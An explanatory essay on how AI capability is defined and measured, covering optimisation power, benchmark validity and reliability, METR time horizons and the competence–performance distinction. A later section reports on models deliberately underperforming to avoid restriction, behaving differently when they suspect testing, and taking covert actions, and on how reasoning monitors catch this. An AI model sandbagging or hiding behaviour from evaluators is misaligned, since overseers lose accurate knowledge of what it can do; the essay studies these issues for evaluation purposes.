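# Defining and Measuring AI Capability: Optimisation Power, Benchmark Scores and Task Completion

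## Three ways to say what an AI system can do

An AI system's capability is what it would succeed at with specified tools, computing time and phrasing of the request. Nobody can observe capability directly, so researchers estimate it from what systems do in tests, in roughly three ways. Some work out how rare a system's result is among all possible results. Most give the system a fixed set of questions and count the correct answers. Others sort tasks by how long they take a skilled person and look for the length at which the system starts to fail. A system can look strong by one method and weak by another.

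*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists engineers, buyers, regulators and journalists among the people who rely on AI test scores, each for a different purpose. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have heavier legal duties. Forecasters use test results to extrapolate trends. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures skill at software and AI research because it worries that systems could take over the work of improving AI, and that progress would then become very rapid. In a September 2025 interview for AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said METR would be a lot more concerned once systems could finish jobs that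 take a person a 40-hour week. He called this a heuristic and admitted that nobody really knows where the threshold is.

### One sorting program, measured three ways

Suppose someone asks an AI system to write a program that sorts a list of numbers, and to make it fast.

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a general measure of how strongly a process steers towards what it prefers. It takes the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved and converts it into bits. Suppose an AI system writes a 500-character program that sorts a million numbers in a tenth of a second. A keyboard with 100 symbols can produce 100^500, or 10^1000, texts of that length. Hardly any are working programs, fewer of those sort numbers, and fewer still sort them quickly. The smaller the fraction of texts that would do at least as well, the less plausible it is that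 luck produced the program.

The calculation requires a ranking of outcomes from worse to better and a way of counting or weighting the possible outcomes. The evaluator has to choose both, and different choices give different numbers for the same program. For example, they must decide whether a program that finishes in a tenth of a second but crashes on an empty list is better or worse than a slower one that never crashes, and whether to count every string of characters as a possible outcome or only those that run.

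A benchmark avoids most of these difficulties. Branford and Kraft adopt Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric, which its makers present as representing a task or ability. It might contain 500 programming questions, one of them about sorting, with automatic checks for each. A system whose programs pass the checks on 410 questions scores 82%. The sorting program earns one mark whether it is barely quick enough or the fastest anyone has written, so the score doesn't measure quality above the pass mark. But the benchmark covers 500 problems instead of one, and anyone can test a rival system on the same questions at little cost. Benchmarks are by far the most common method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes automatically graded tests, often with a language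 model as the grader, as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI capabilities.

A fixed set of questions becomes less useful as AI systems improve. Rein told AXRP that the questions in a benchmark tend to be about equally hard, so systems go from scoring near the bottom to scoring so close to the maximum that the scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, so comparing a system from 2017 with one from 2025 means comparing results on two different tests and arguing about how much harder the later one is.

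METR compares tasks of very different sizes by how long they take people. A skilled programmer might need fifteen minutes to write a decent sorting routine, a day to write one that handles files too large for the computer's memory, and some months to build a database around it. A system's time horizon, as METR calls it, is the task length beyond which the system fails more often than it succeeds. Task length is measured in human working time, and the system may finish a day's task in minutes.

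Rein had another reason for choosing time. Most benchmarks rank questions by how few people can answer them. By that standard AI systems already looked like geniuses, because they could solve olympiad mathematics, yet they failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Sorting tasks by how long they take people with suitable expertise might come closer to measuring the ability to complete a piece of work, though Rein called this an open question. However, human effort may be a poor guide to what is hard for machines. Rein gave an example while discussing whether pay would be a better yardstick than time. Shortly before electronic calculators, anyone who judged the difficulty of multiplying ten-digit numbers by the cost of paying human computers would have thought it far beyond machines, which could soon do it very well. The example also counts against time, at least to some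 extent.

### A quality, a procedure and a number

Each method involves a quality that someone cares about, a procedure, and a resulting number. People often quote the number and leave the rest vague. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured.

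Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from social science that splits the quality being measured into two levels. The top level, the background concept, is the loose bundle of things people mean by a phrase such as "good at programming". The level below, the systematised concept, is an explicit definition, such as the share of self-contained programming problems that a system solves correctly at the first attempt. The instrument (the 500 questions and their automatic checks) and the measurement (82%) follow. Separating the levels helps distinguish arguments about the definition from arguments about the instrument. Someone who thinks that good programming includes writing code that other people can read disagrees with the definition, and better checks will not settle that. Someone who thinks the checks let slow programs through accepts the definition but wants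 a better instrument.

A benchmark score also supports some claims better than others. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and so scores 75%. One could reasonably infer that the system would also do well on linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the two kinds of problem draw on similar techniques. The score is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems reveal little about. The test is still worth keeping, even though it doesn't support the second inference well.

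### Validity and reliability

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the standard treatment. It uses "construct" to mean an attribute that a researcher supposes people have and that shows in their test performance. Some tests are useful without a construct. For example, an employer who finds that a block-stacking test predicts who will do well in a factory can use it without caring about block-stacking or what lies behind it. But a tester who says that the score measures "some attribute or quality which is not 'operationally defined'", meaning that the attribute is more than the result of a set procedure, has to argue for that claim. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the quality it is said to measure.

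Their main example of such an argument is a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. Nobody needs to dispute that correlation. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead. If the scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale (0.68) and with acquaintances' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45), but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, then the anxiety interpretation remains plausible and the ambition interpretation becomes much less plausible.

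Cronbach and Meehl treated validity as a matter of degree, and sometimes one can put bounds on it. For example, a test might be intended to measure creativity, defined as having nothing to do with knowledge. If scores correlate at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If they correlate at 0.60 with performance on laboratory puzzles that do require creativity, then tentatively at least 0.60², or 36%, is relevant. The share that reflects creativity is therefore between 36% and 84%. Few AI benchmarks come with even such wide bounds.

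One of their checks of validity is whether coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their schoolwork. If it doesn't, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. This check applies to AI almost unchanged. Developers coach their AI systems all the time, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that when a benchmark misses the ability developers care about, further training may amount to teaching to the test.

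The psychometrician Denny Borsboom rejects the idea that validity comes in degrees. He holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, adopts his view. If "programming ability" turns out to be a collection of unrelated skills, then on this view no test measures it, however well the scores predict other things. Cronbach and Meehl's looser notion is more useful for AI at present, because researchers mostly cannot say which attributes their systems have.

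Reliability, a separate property, is the degree to which a procedure gives the same result when repeated. In the standard model, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E, and the reliability of the test is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If the scores of a group of systems have a variance of 100 and error accounts for 20 of it, the reliability is 0.8. Timing the sorting program on a computer that is busy with other work adds random error. So does rewording a benchmark's questions, even for a system that always gives the same answer to the same wording.

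A test must be reliable to measure anything well, but reliability alone does not make it valid. Truong and Koyejo give the extreme example of a benchmark made of 1,000 copies of one easy question. Its items would produce almost perfectly consistent results, but its validity would be close to zero.

### What kind of number

Even a valid and reliable score may not support the arithmetic that people do with it. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how far one can alter the numbers without changing the information they carry. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give only the order, not the size of the gaps, so any other labels that kept the order would work as well. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale. Equal differences in the numbers mean equal differences in temperature, but the zero is a convention, so it makes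 no sense to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Length is a ratio scale, with a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one in any unit. Statisticians have disputed this scheme ever since, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it to dictate methods of analysis, but it is good enough to catch some common mistakes.

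The mistakes matter most in claims about the speed of progress. Suppose the best systems score 20, 40 and 60 on a test in successive years, so progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 400, 1,600 and 3,600, and progress appears to speed up. Taking their square roots gives about 4.5, 6.3 and 7.7, and progress appears to slow down. The order of the systems is the same each time. If the score is only an ordinal measure of capability, there is no fact about which of the three pictures is right, and anyone who forecasts by extending one of the curves has chosen it arbitrarily.

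With all three methods, equal differences in the number may not reflect equal differences in capability. Human time is a ratio scale, so a four-hour job is twice as long as a two-hour job, but a system that can do the longer job isn't necessarily twice as capable. The number of questions answered is a count, though going from 50% to 60% may take much less improvement than going from 85% to 95%. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, but the definition doesn't make each halving equally hard to achieve. Stevens described tests of human intelligence similarly, as "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". Psychologists averaged the scores anyway, and he conceded that this often led to fruitful results.

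### Intelligence and capability

Some authors use "intelligence" and "capability" to mean the same thing. In a single answer on AXRP, Rein describes hard questions both as the usual way to show that one system is "smarter" than another and as one axis along which to measure capabilities. Others distinguish the two. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which includes breadth and efficient use of resources, and declines to equate it with the number of bits a system achieves in any one domain.

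In comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, readers gave examples in which intelligence differs from the power to bring about outcomes. In one, a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about things that Einstein cannot, but nobody would call the idiot more intelligent. In another, a brilliant AI can think about anything but cannot affect the outside world because its computer has no connection to it.

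From here on, "intelligence" appears only where an author uses the word, and in that author's sense. "Capability" always comes with a statement of conditions, which handles both cases. The idiot can spend a fortune only with the password. The isolated AI can accomplish nothing outside its computer as things stand, but might accomplish a great deal if someone plugged in a network cable.

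## Capability as distinct from performance

Cognitive scientists have long separated what someone knows from what they do with it on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in 1965, calling the knowledge competence and its use performance. A native speaker of English who slips and says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who cannot follow a sentence with four nested clauses probably knows the grammar but has run out of working memory.

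*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) criticises people who compare humans with machines for neglecting this distinction, and describes what psychologists have learned by using it. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used a test that required no hand control, and found that infants stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Similarly, chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but this might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but no grammar. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure is much better evidence that chimpanzees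 lack the capacity for language.

Firestone wanted comparisons between people and machines to be fair to both. For example, an image classifier often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can usually call a picture whatever they like, so some of the difference in their answers may come from the list. Researchers can impose the machine's limits on people, human limits on the machine, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

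Defining a language model's competence as knowledge invites an argument about whether language models know anything. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid this argument by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This leaves open which conditions are ideal, and most of the practical difficulty is in deciding which ones are.

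### The conditional analysis

Philosophers have proposed, since at least G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, that a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. Philosophers have since adapted this conditional analysis to language models. In their version, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across many requests for X whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was aiming at X. The background conditions include the wording of the request, the procedure for picking words from the model's probabilities, and any tools.

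A model may reliably succeed at X under some conditions by doing something other than X that happens to give the right output. For example, it may repeat benchmark answers it memorised during training, or copy an answer contained in the prompt. A simpler definition of capability, which required reliable success but not trying, would wrongly count these cases as the ability to do X.

A model can be "trying" in this sense without having intentions. One test is whether its output changes when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers 42 when asked for 17 plus 25. If it is adding, changing 25 to 26 should change the answer to 43, and replacing "plus" with "added to" should leave it at 42. A model instructed to always answer 42 fails the first check, and one instructed to pick a random number between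 40 and 50 will usually fail the second. Checks like these have shown that real models sometimes give correct answers by coincidence. BERT, a language model from 2018, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples researchers built to make those shortcuts fail.

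The evaluator then sets aside the outputs that were not attempts and counts successes among the rest. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 38 of the other 40 correctly. Its benchmark score is 38%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. The second figure is a better measure of capability under this analysis, provided the 40 questions were not the easy ones. If the model had attempted only three questions, three correct answers would be weak evidence about how it would do on the other 97.

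This test of trying has gaps. In translation, almost any change to the source text changes the correct translation, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. It is also unclear how much researchers must reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping. If two internal processes would produce the same outputs in every case, no behavioural test can distinguish them, so researchers would have to look inside the model.

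A deeper problem concerns models that never try. If a developer trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to produce hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can. Similarly, someone with a severe phobia could pick up a spider if they tried, but may be unable to try. One repair is to say that a model can do X only if it also gives a reasonable probability to outputs that would count as taking some action that leads to X. The hate speech case was hypothetical for the models of 2023, since a little further training was enough to undo their refusals.

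### How reliable is reliable?

The analysis sets no threshold for reliability, and the right threshold depends on the purpose. A 1% success rate makes a system useless for bookkeeping but may be alarming when someone asks it for help with a weapon.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the threshold explicit. Let P(q) be the probability that a model solves task q within a given computing budget. If P(q) is below a tiny number ε, the task is out of the model's reach. If P(q) is at least δ, the model has the capability. A higher δ excludes more lucky guesses. The model sometimes solves tasks in between. A task with a success probability of 0.6 counts as a capability if δ is 0.5 but not if δ is 0.8.

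In practice, models seem to succeed at many tasks either almost always or almost never. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR runs each task six times. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Moving δ from 0.5 to 0.8 would probably change few verdicts for the first two groups.

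Six failed runs don't show that a model can never do a task, though. A model with a 10% chance of success on each run will fail all six with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At the usual 95% confidence level, six straight failures rule out only success rates above roughly 39%.

A single failed question is even weaker evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that the model may have had an unlucky run, the wording may have been ambiguous, or the grading software may have misread the answer. It proposes grouping questions with similar features and looking for a stable pattern within each group.

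### Which conditions count

The conditional analysis requires only that the model succeed under *some* conditions, so whether it has a capability depends partly on what counts as part of the model. The philosophers who adapted the analysis to AI identify a model with its architecture and its weights, the numbers fixed by training. They therefore treat prompts, tools and content filters as background conditions. Further training changes the weights, which makes it a different model. But if very little training is enough to bring out X, that is indirect evidence that the original model could already do X.

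The choice of boundary affects published scores. Anthropic, an AI company, sells one underlying model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for access to Mythos. In the previous pair, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, according to Anthropic results highlighted by the software blogger paddo in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). The cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable's score even though, by paddo's account, the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The weights were identical, so on the conditional analysis the two have the same capability. A customer deciding whether to pay for Fable should still use the lower score, while someone worried about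 what thieves could do with stolen weights should use the higher one.

Differences in training can matter far more. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured how often models took covert actions, averaged over 24 test environments. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports a rate of 2.46% for GPT-5 and 28.36% for a "helpful-only" version, a label that developers generally use for a model without the usual safety training. These rates measure the models' behaviour rather than their capability, but they show that the ordinary behaviour of a released model can be a poor guide to the behaviour of a closely related one.

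A prompt that suits one model may hamper another, so giving both the same prompt may not be a fair way to compare what they can do. For that comparison, each model should get the conditions that suit it best, as long as they don't give away the answer. Finding those conditions takes a lot of work, and a developer may put more effort into its own model than into a rival's. Identical prompts are still sensible for testing how the models will serve people who type plain requests and don't adjust them.

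### Failures with other causes

Millière and Rathkopf call a cause of failure auxiliary if it is separate from the ability the test is meant to measure, and they describe several ways such causes affect language models.

One reason a model may perform below its capability is that the task makes an extra demand. To test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, a researcher could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to answer 1 or 2 for the better sentence. Or they could compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Hu and Frank tried both approaches across models of different sizes and found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. Judging a sentence on request is a further skill, and some models that track grammar well do it badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether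 a model can follow a story character's false belief. A model without training in answering questions may fail to reply in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability.

Extra demands can also spoil comparisons with people. Lakretz and colleagues found that humans beat language models on sentences in which several clauses separate a subject from its verb, but the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better.

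Too little computation is another auxiliary cause of failure. Models often fail when they must answer at once but succeed when they can write out intermediate steps. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can take more or fewer internal steps without writing anything. In one test sentence, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. The model ranked "jars" higher with few steps and "glow sticks" higher with more.

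Interference inside a network can also keep a capability from showing in its performance. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method for solving the problems, but it still held memorised answers, which made it perform badly on new problems until later training removed them.

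The distinction between capability and performance could let a model's defenders explain away every failure. A dispute about analogies shows how hard the line can be to draw. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles, such as working out what should happen to MNO if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and took the models' worse results as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool for running code.

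Millière and Rathkopf favour the reply and suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from other parts. This criterion is reasonable but hard to apply without looking inside the model. An easier check is to remove the supposed obstacle. If counting is the problem, a model that can run code should do about as well on the shuffled alphabet as on the normal one. If it still does much worse, the supposed obstacle does not explain the failure, as was also the case for Nim.

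### Why success shows more than failure

On the conditional analysis, "M can do X" means that M succeeds at X under some suitable set of conditions. An evaluator can establish this by finding one set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds, provided the success is genuine, since a memorised answer shows very little. To establish that M *cannot* do X, the evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, tool and budget that might have worked, which nobody can do. A failure may therefore show only that the evaluator elicited the capability poorly, although failures become more informative as the attempts at elicitation grow more varied and determined.

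This complicates safety testing, which often aims to show that a system cannot do something dangerous. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set the bound. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on trends across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It had also seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success.

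METR usually separates elicitation from measurement to try to make a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks a capability. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. They try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose the scaffold that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then move to a larger, separate test set and launch the six runs per task, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process. Afterwards they check whether the text limit was large enough and look for cheating. Tuning the setup on separate tasks lets them work hard at elicitation without fitting the setup to the test.

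### Underperformance and suspicion of being tested

This assumes that a model does its best when the conditions are right. A model might instead do badly on purpose, for instance if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Under the conditional analysis, such a model isn't trying, so its failures should not count against its capability. But a deliberate failure can look just like one caused by a lack of capability, and better prompts and tools won't necessarily help.

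METR checked for strategic underperformance in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that such underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Reviewing the reasoning works only if the text reveals underperformance when it occurs. In separate experiments, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always revealed enough for an automated monitor to notice. This supports reading the reasoning to catch complicated scheming, but gives less assurance about anything a model can do without written reasoning.

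A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, even if it has no plan to hide its abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. The same month, it reported that Mythos 5 did not always state such awareness, so reading its output would miss some cases.

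It is harder to show that a model's suspicion of being tested changes its behaviour than to detect the suspicion. Apollo Research withdrew a correlation that it had taken as clear evidence that GPT-5 deceived less when it suspected a test. In general, such a correlation can arise even if suspicion has no effect on deception, for example if the scenarios that look most artificial also offer the least reason to deceive.

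Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, with tools that read a model's internal states. An AI judge then scored each transcript from its automated behaviour tests from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The figures come from tests of conduct, so they don't show how often suspicion raises or lowers a score on a programming test.

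## Optimisation power: how small a target was hit

Optimisation power is calculated from an outcome that a system has brought about, so it measures performance. Inferring capability from it requires further argument. Yudkowsky (2008) described the calculation in *Optimization*, a month before *Measuring Optimization Power* appeared.

First, list the possible outcomes and rank them by what the system prefers. Give each outcome a weight. If the list is finite and nothing favours one outcome over another, simply count them. Then add up the weight of every outcome at least as good as the one the system achieved, including that one, and divide by the total. The result is a fraction, and minus its base-two logarithm is the optimisation power in bits:

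OP(x) = −log₂ P(y ≽ x)

Here x is the outcome achieved, and P(y ≽ x) is the share of the total weight that falls on outcomes y at least as good as x.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that compares several versions of the measure, gives the example of a system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits.

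Because the measure is logarithmic, bits from independent tasks add up. A system that hits a target covering a quarter of the possibilities in one task (2 bits) and an eighth in an unrelated one (3 bits) has hit 1/32 of the combined possibilities, or 5 bits. A few bits show very little, though, since someone picking blindly among the eight outcomes would average about 1.1 bits.

For the sorting program described earlier, the list contains 10^1000 possible texts. If 10^400 of them would sort at least as fast, the program scores about 1,993 bits. Nobody knows the real number. Yudkowsky accepts that exact figures cannot be obtained for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal that practical methods can approximate.

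### The baseline distribution

The weights are meant to be the probabilities of outcomes without the system's effort. The score then reflects how surprising the result would be to someone who thought no optimiser was at work.

Suppose a program breaks into an account whose password is "lamp". An alphabet of 32 symbols gives 32⁴, or 1,048,576, four-character strings, so the program scores 20 bits if every string is equally likely. But people tend to choose words, and against a dictionary of 1,024 equally likely words the program scores 10 bits. If the evaluator knows that the owner always picks one of four household objects, with equal probability, it scores 2 bits. All three scores are correct for the same break-in, but the first compares the program with someone typing random characters, the second with someone guessing English words, and the third with someone guessing among the four objects.

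People may choose a demanding baseline without noticing. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that a solution a person sees at once will seem probable to that person, and so unimpressive, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people in 2008 kept saying AI had made no progress.

It is often unclear what "without the system's effort" means. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, asks whether to imagine that the system never existed or that it exists but does nothing. This question is manageable for an AI in a sealed box but much harder for evolution or a forest fire. A reader suggested replacing the system's output with random noise, but random output can do a lot of damage. A car with random signals going to its controls lurches about and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still, so almost any driver looks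 skilled against the random baseline.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests fixing a reference agent, possibly one that does nothing, and using its results as the baseline. This is probably the most practical option for AI, since an evaluator could use last year's model. The bits would then measure how surprising the new result would be if the old model had produced it, and their meaning would change whenever the reference did.

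Some readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a more fundamental objection. If the score depends on the observer's expectations, an observer who fully understood a system would never be surprised by it, so nothing would count as an optimiser. One reply was that the observer should estimate the surprise as if no optimiser were present, whatever they actually believe. That seems right, but it means the observer has to work out what would happen without an optimiser. Another reader remarked that getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and that nearly the whole problem is working out default probabilities that reflect this.

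Even with a good baseline, inferring an optimiser from a high score requires knowing how likely that score would be if an optimiser were present. Suppose that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by luck only once in 1,024 tries.

### The preference ordering

In a comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson raised a problem with the ranking. Unless something limits which preferences a system might have, one can explain any behaviour as the successful pursuit of some preference. Suppose 30 coin flips give a random-looking sequence. Someone could declare afterwards that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence, and credit that mind with 30 bits of optimisation power. Hanson added that this problem didn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

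Yudkowsky replied that a claim about preferences is worth making only if it helps to predict something in advance, and compared this with shortening a message. It takes 30 bits to tell a friend the sequence of flips, and at least another 30 to say that a mind wants that sequence, since the message has to spell out what the mind wants. So the theory saves nothing at first, but if the same sequence comes up on the next 30 flips, the theory has predicted it and saves 30 bits. Most things that people find it useful to call optimisers keep the same preferences long enough to allow such predictions.

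Talk of goals becomes useful when the end is easier to predict than the steps. An opponent of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could much more easily predict that it would win than which moves it would make. Being able to predict the end is not quite sufficient either, because if a coin always lands heads, saying so is simpler than saying that it wants to land heads.

The method also fails when outcomes have no consistent ranking. In evolution, for example, one gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. No outcome in such a cycle is better than the others, so the method cannot count how many outcomes are at least as good as the one reached.

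In tests of AI systems, the evaluator can avoid Hanson's problem by writing down the ranking before the test. The score then measures how well the outcome suits the evaluator, whose goal may differ from the system's. A model that deliberately gives the worst of a million answers scores 0 bits on the evaluator's ranking and about 20 bits on the reverse ranking.

### Exhaustive search

The formula has no term for time, memory or the number of attempts. Tim Tyler, another commenter on *Optimization*, pointed out that the "best" algorithm by this standard is usually exhaustive search. On a finite list, no method can score higher than one that checks everything. A program that tries all 1,048,576 strings will eventually reach "lamp" and score 20 bits, the same as a program that works out the password from a photograph of the owner's desk and gets it right first time.

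The argument continued four years later under Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). A defender of the measure said that it already accounts for resource use indirectly, because a system that runs out of time achieves nothing. For example, an AI scores zero if its exhaustive search needs ten years and someone is going to smash it in one. The critic answered that exhaustive search would then have one score for ten minutes and another for ten years. The defender agreed, since the score belongs to a particular system, with its code, hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

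That makes the measure coherent, but someone must still decide where the system ends. A reader of *Optimization* imagined two identical computers buried on the Moon, only one of which had enough energy nearby to get itself out. That computer has a much better chance of affecting the future, but whether it is more powerful than the other depends on whether the energy counts as part of the system.

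Yudkowsky distinguishes power, the ability to shape the world, from intelligence, the ability to do so with few resources. *Optimization* therefore suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. A much later comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly distinguishes power, which others can observe without knowing how a system searches, from effort, which is roughly the number of search steps times the resources each step uses.

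The distinction between power and efficiency answers Tyler's objection, since exhaustive search is powerful but very inefficient. Dividing power by resources is less convincing, because it requires an exchange rate between time, memory and electricity. It also gives a higher score to a blind search that stops early, because such a search gains only about one bit each time the number of attempts doubles. A blind searcher has a better ratio after ten attempts than after a thousand, though its result is worse.

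### One result in one space

A small target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, observed that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it. A bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there is no slope, or if the slopes lead the wrong way.

A simple climber searches a landscape of 1,024 by 1,024 squares for the highest one. It keeps moving to the highest neighbouring square and stops when every neighbour is lower. If the landscape is a single smooth hill, the climber reaches the summit and scores 20 bits. On a landscape with many peaks, it may stop on a low one. If a quarter of all squares are at least that high, it scores 2 bits. A better searcher, which starts again from many places and compares the peaks it finds, might score 20 bits on both landscapes. Someone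 who tested the two searchers only on the smooth hill would conclude that they were equally good.

Another commenter thought one could convert a hard space into an easy one and then compare target sizes fairly. Legg replied that this is always possible, for instance by sorting all the points from best to worst, but whoever does the sorting has already solved the problem.

A reader of Armstrong's post gave a sharper version. In one task, a program does subtraction: it receives two numbers and must find a third that gives the second when added to the first. In the other, it receives a long logical formula and must find values for the variables that make the formula true. The tasks can be set up so that a random answer has the same chance of success in both, and a correct answer therefore earns the same number of bits. Yet nobody knows a fast general method for the second task, and a program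 with one would be extraordinarily powerful.

When a reader raised the case of the hill climber, Yudkowsky answered that the measure was never meant to describe how a space looks to a particular kind of searcher, because what is hard for one may be easy for another. He said that measuring how impressive a solution is requires a more complicated notion built on this one. This defence of the definition is fair, but it implies that one result in one space doesn't reveal general ability. Averaging over many environments is one possible remedy.

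### Rarity and value

Armstrong complained that the measure shows how hard a solution would be to find by chance, but not how good it is. An AI might find a plan that is ten thousand bits rarer than the best human plan but only slightly better, and nobody would have much reason to fear that AI. One commenter attributed this to the problem being solved rather than to the measure. If half of all plans are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, one bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01.

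Armstrong tentatively proposed measuring how far the system moves the world from the status quo. He had earlier suggested such metrics for designing AIs whose effects stay small, and here a larger change would indicate more optimisation power. The evaluator would no longer need to know the system's goal, and a rare but trivial improvement would count for little. However, an asteroid strike would also score highly, as would an AI that failed catastrophically at its task. The proposal measures impact, which matters for safety, but not whether the system achieved its goal.

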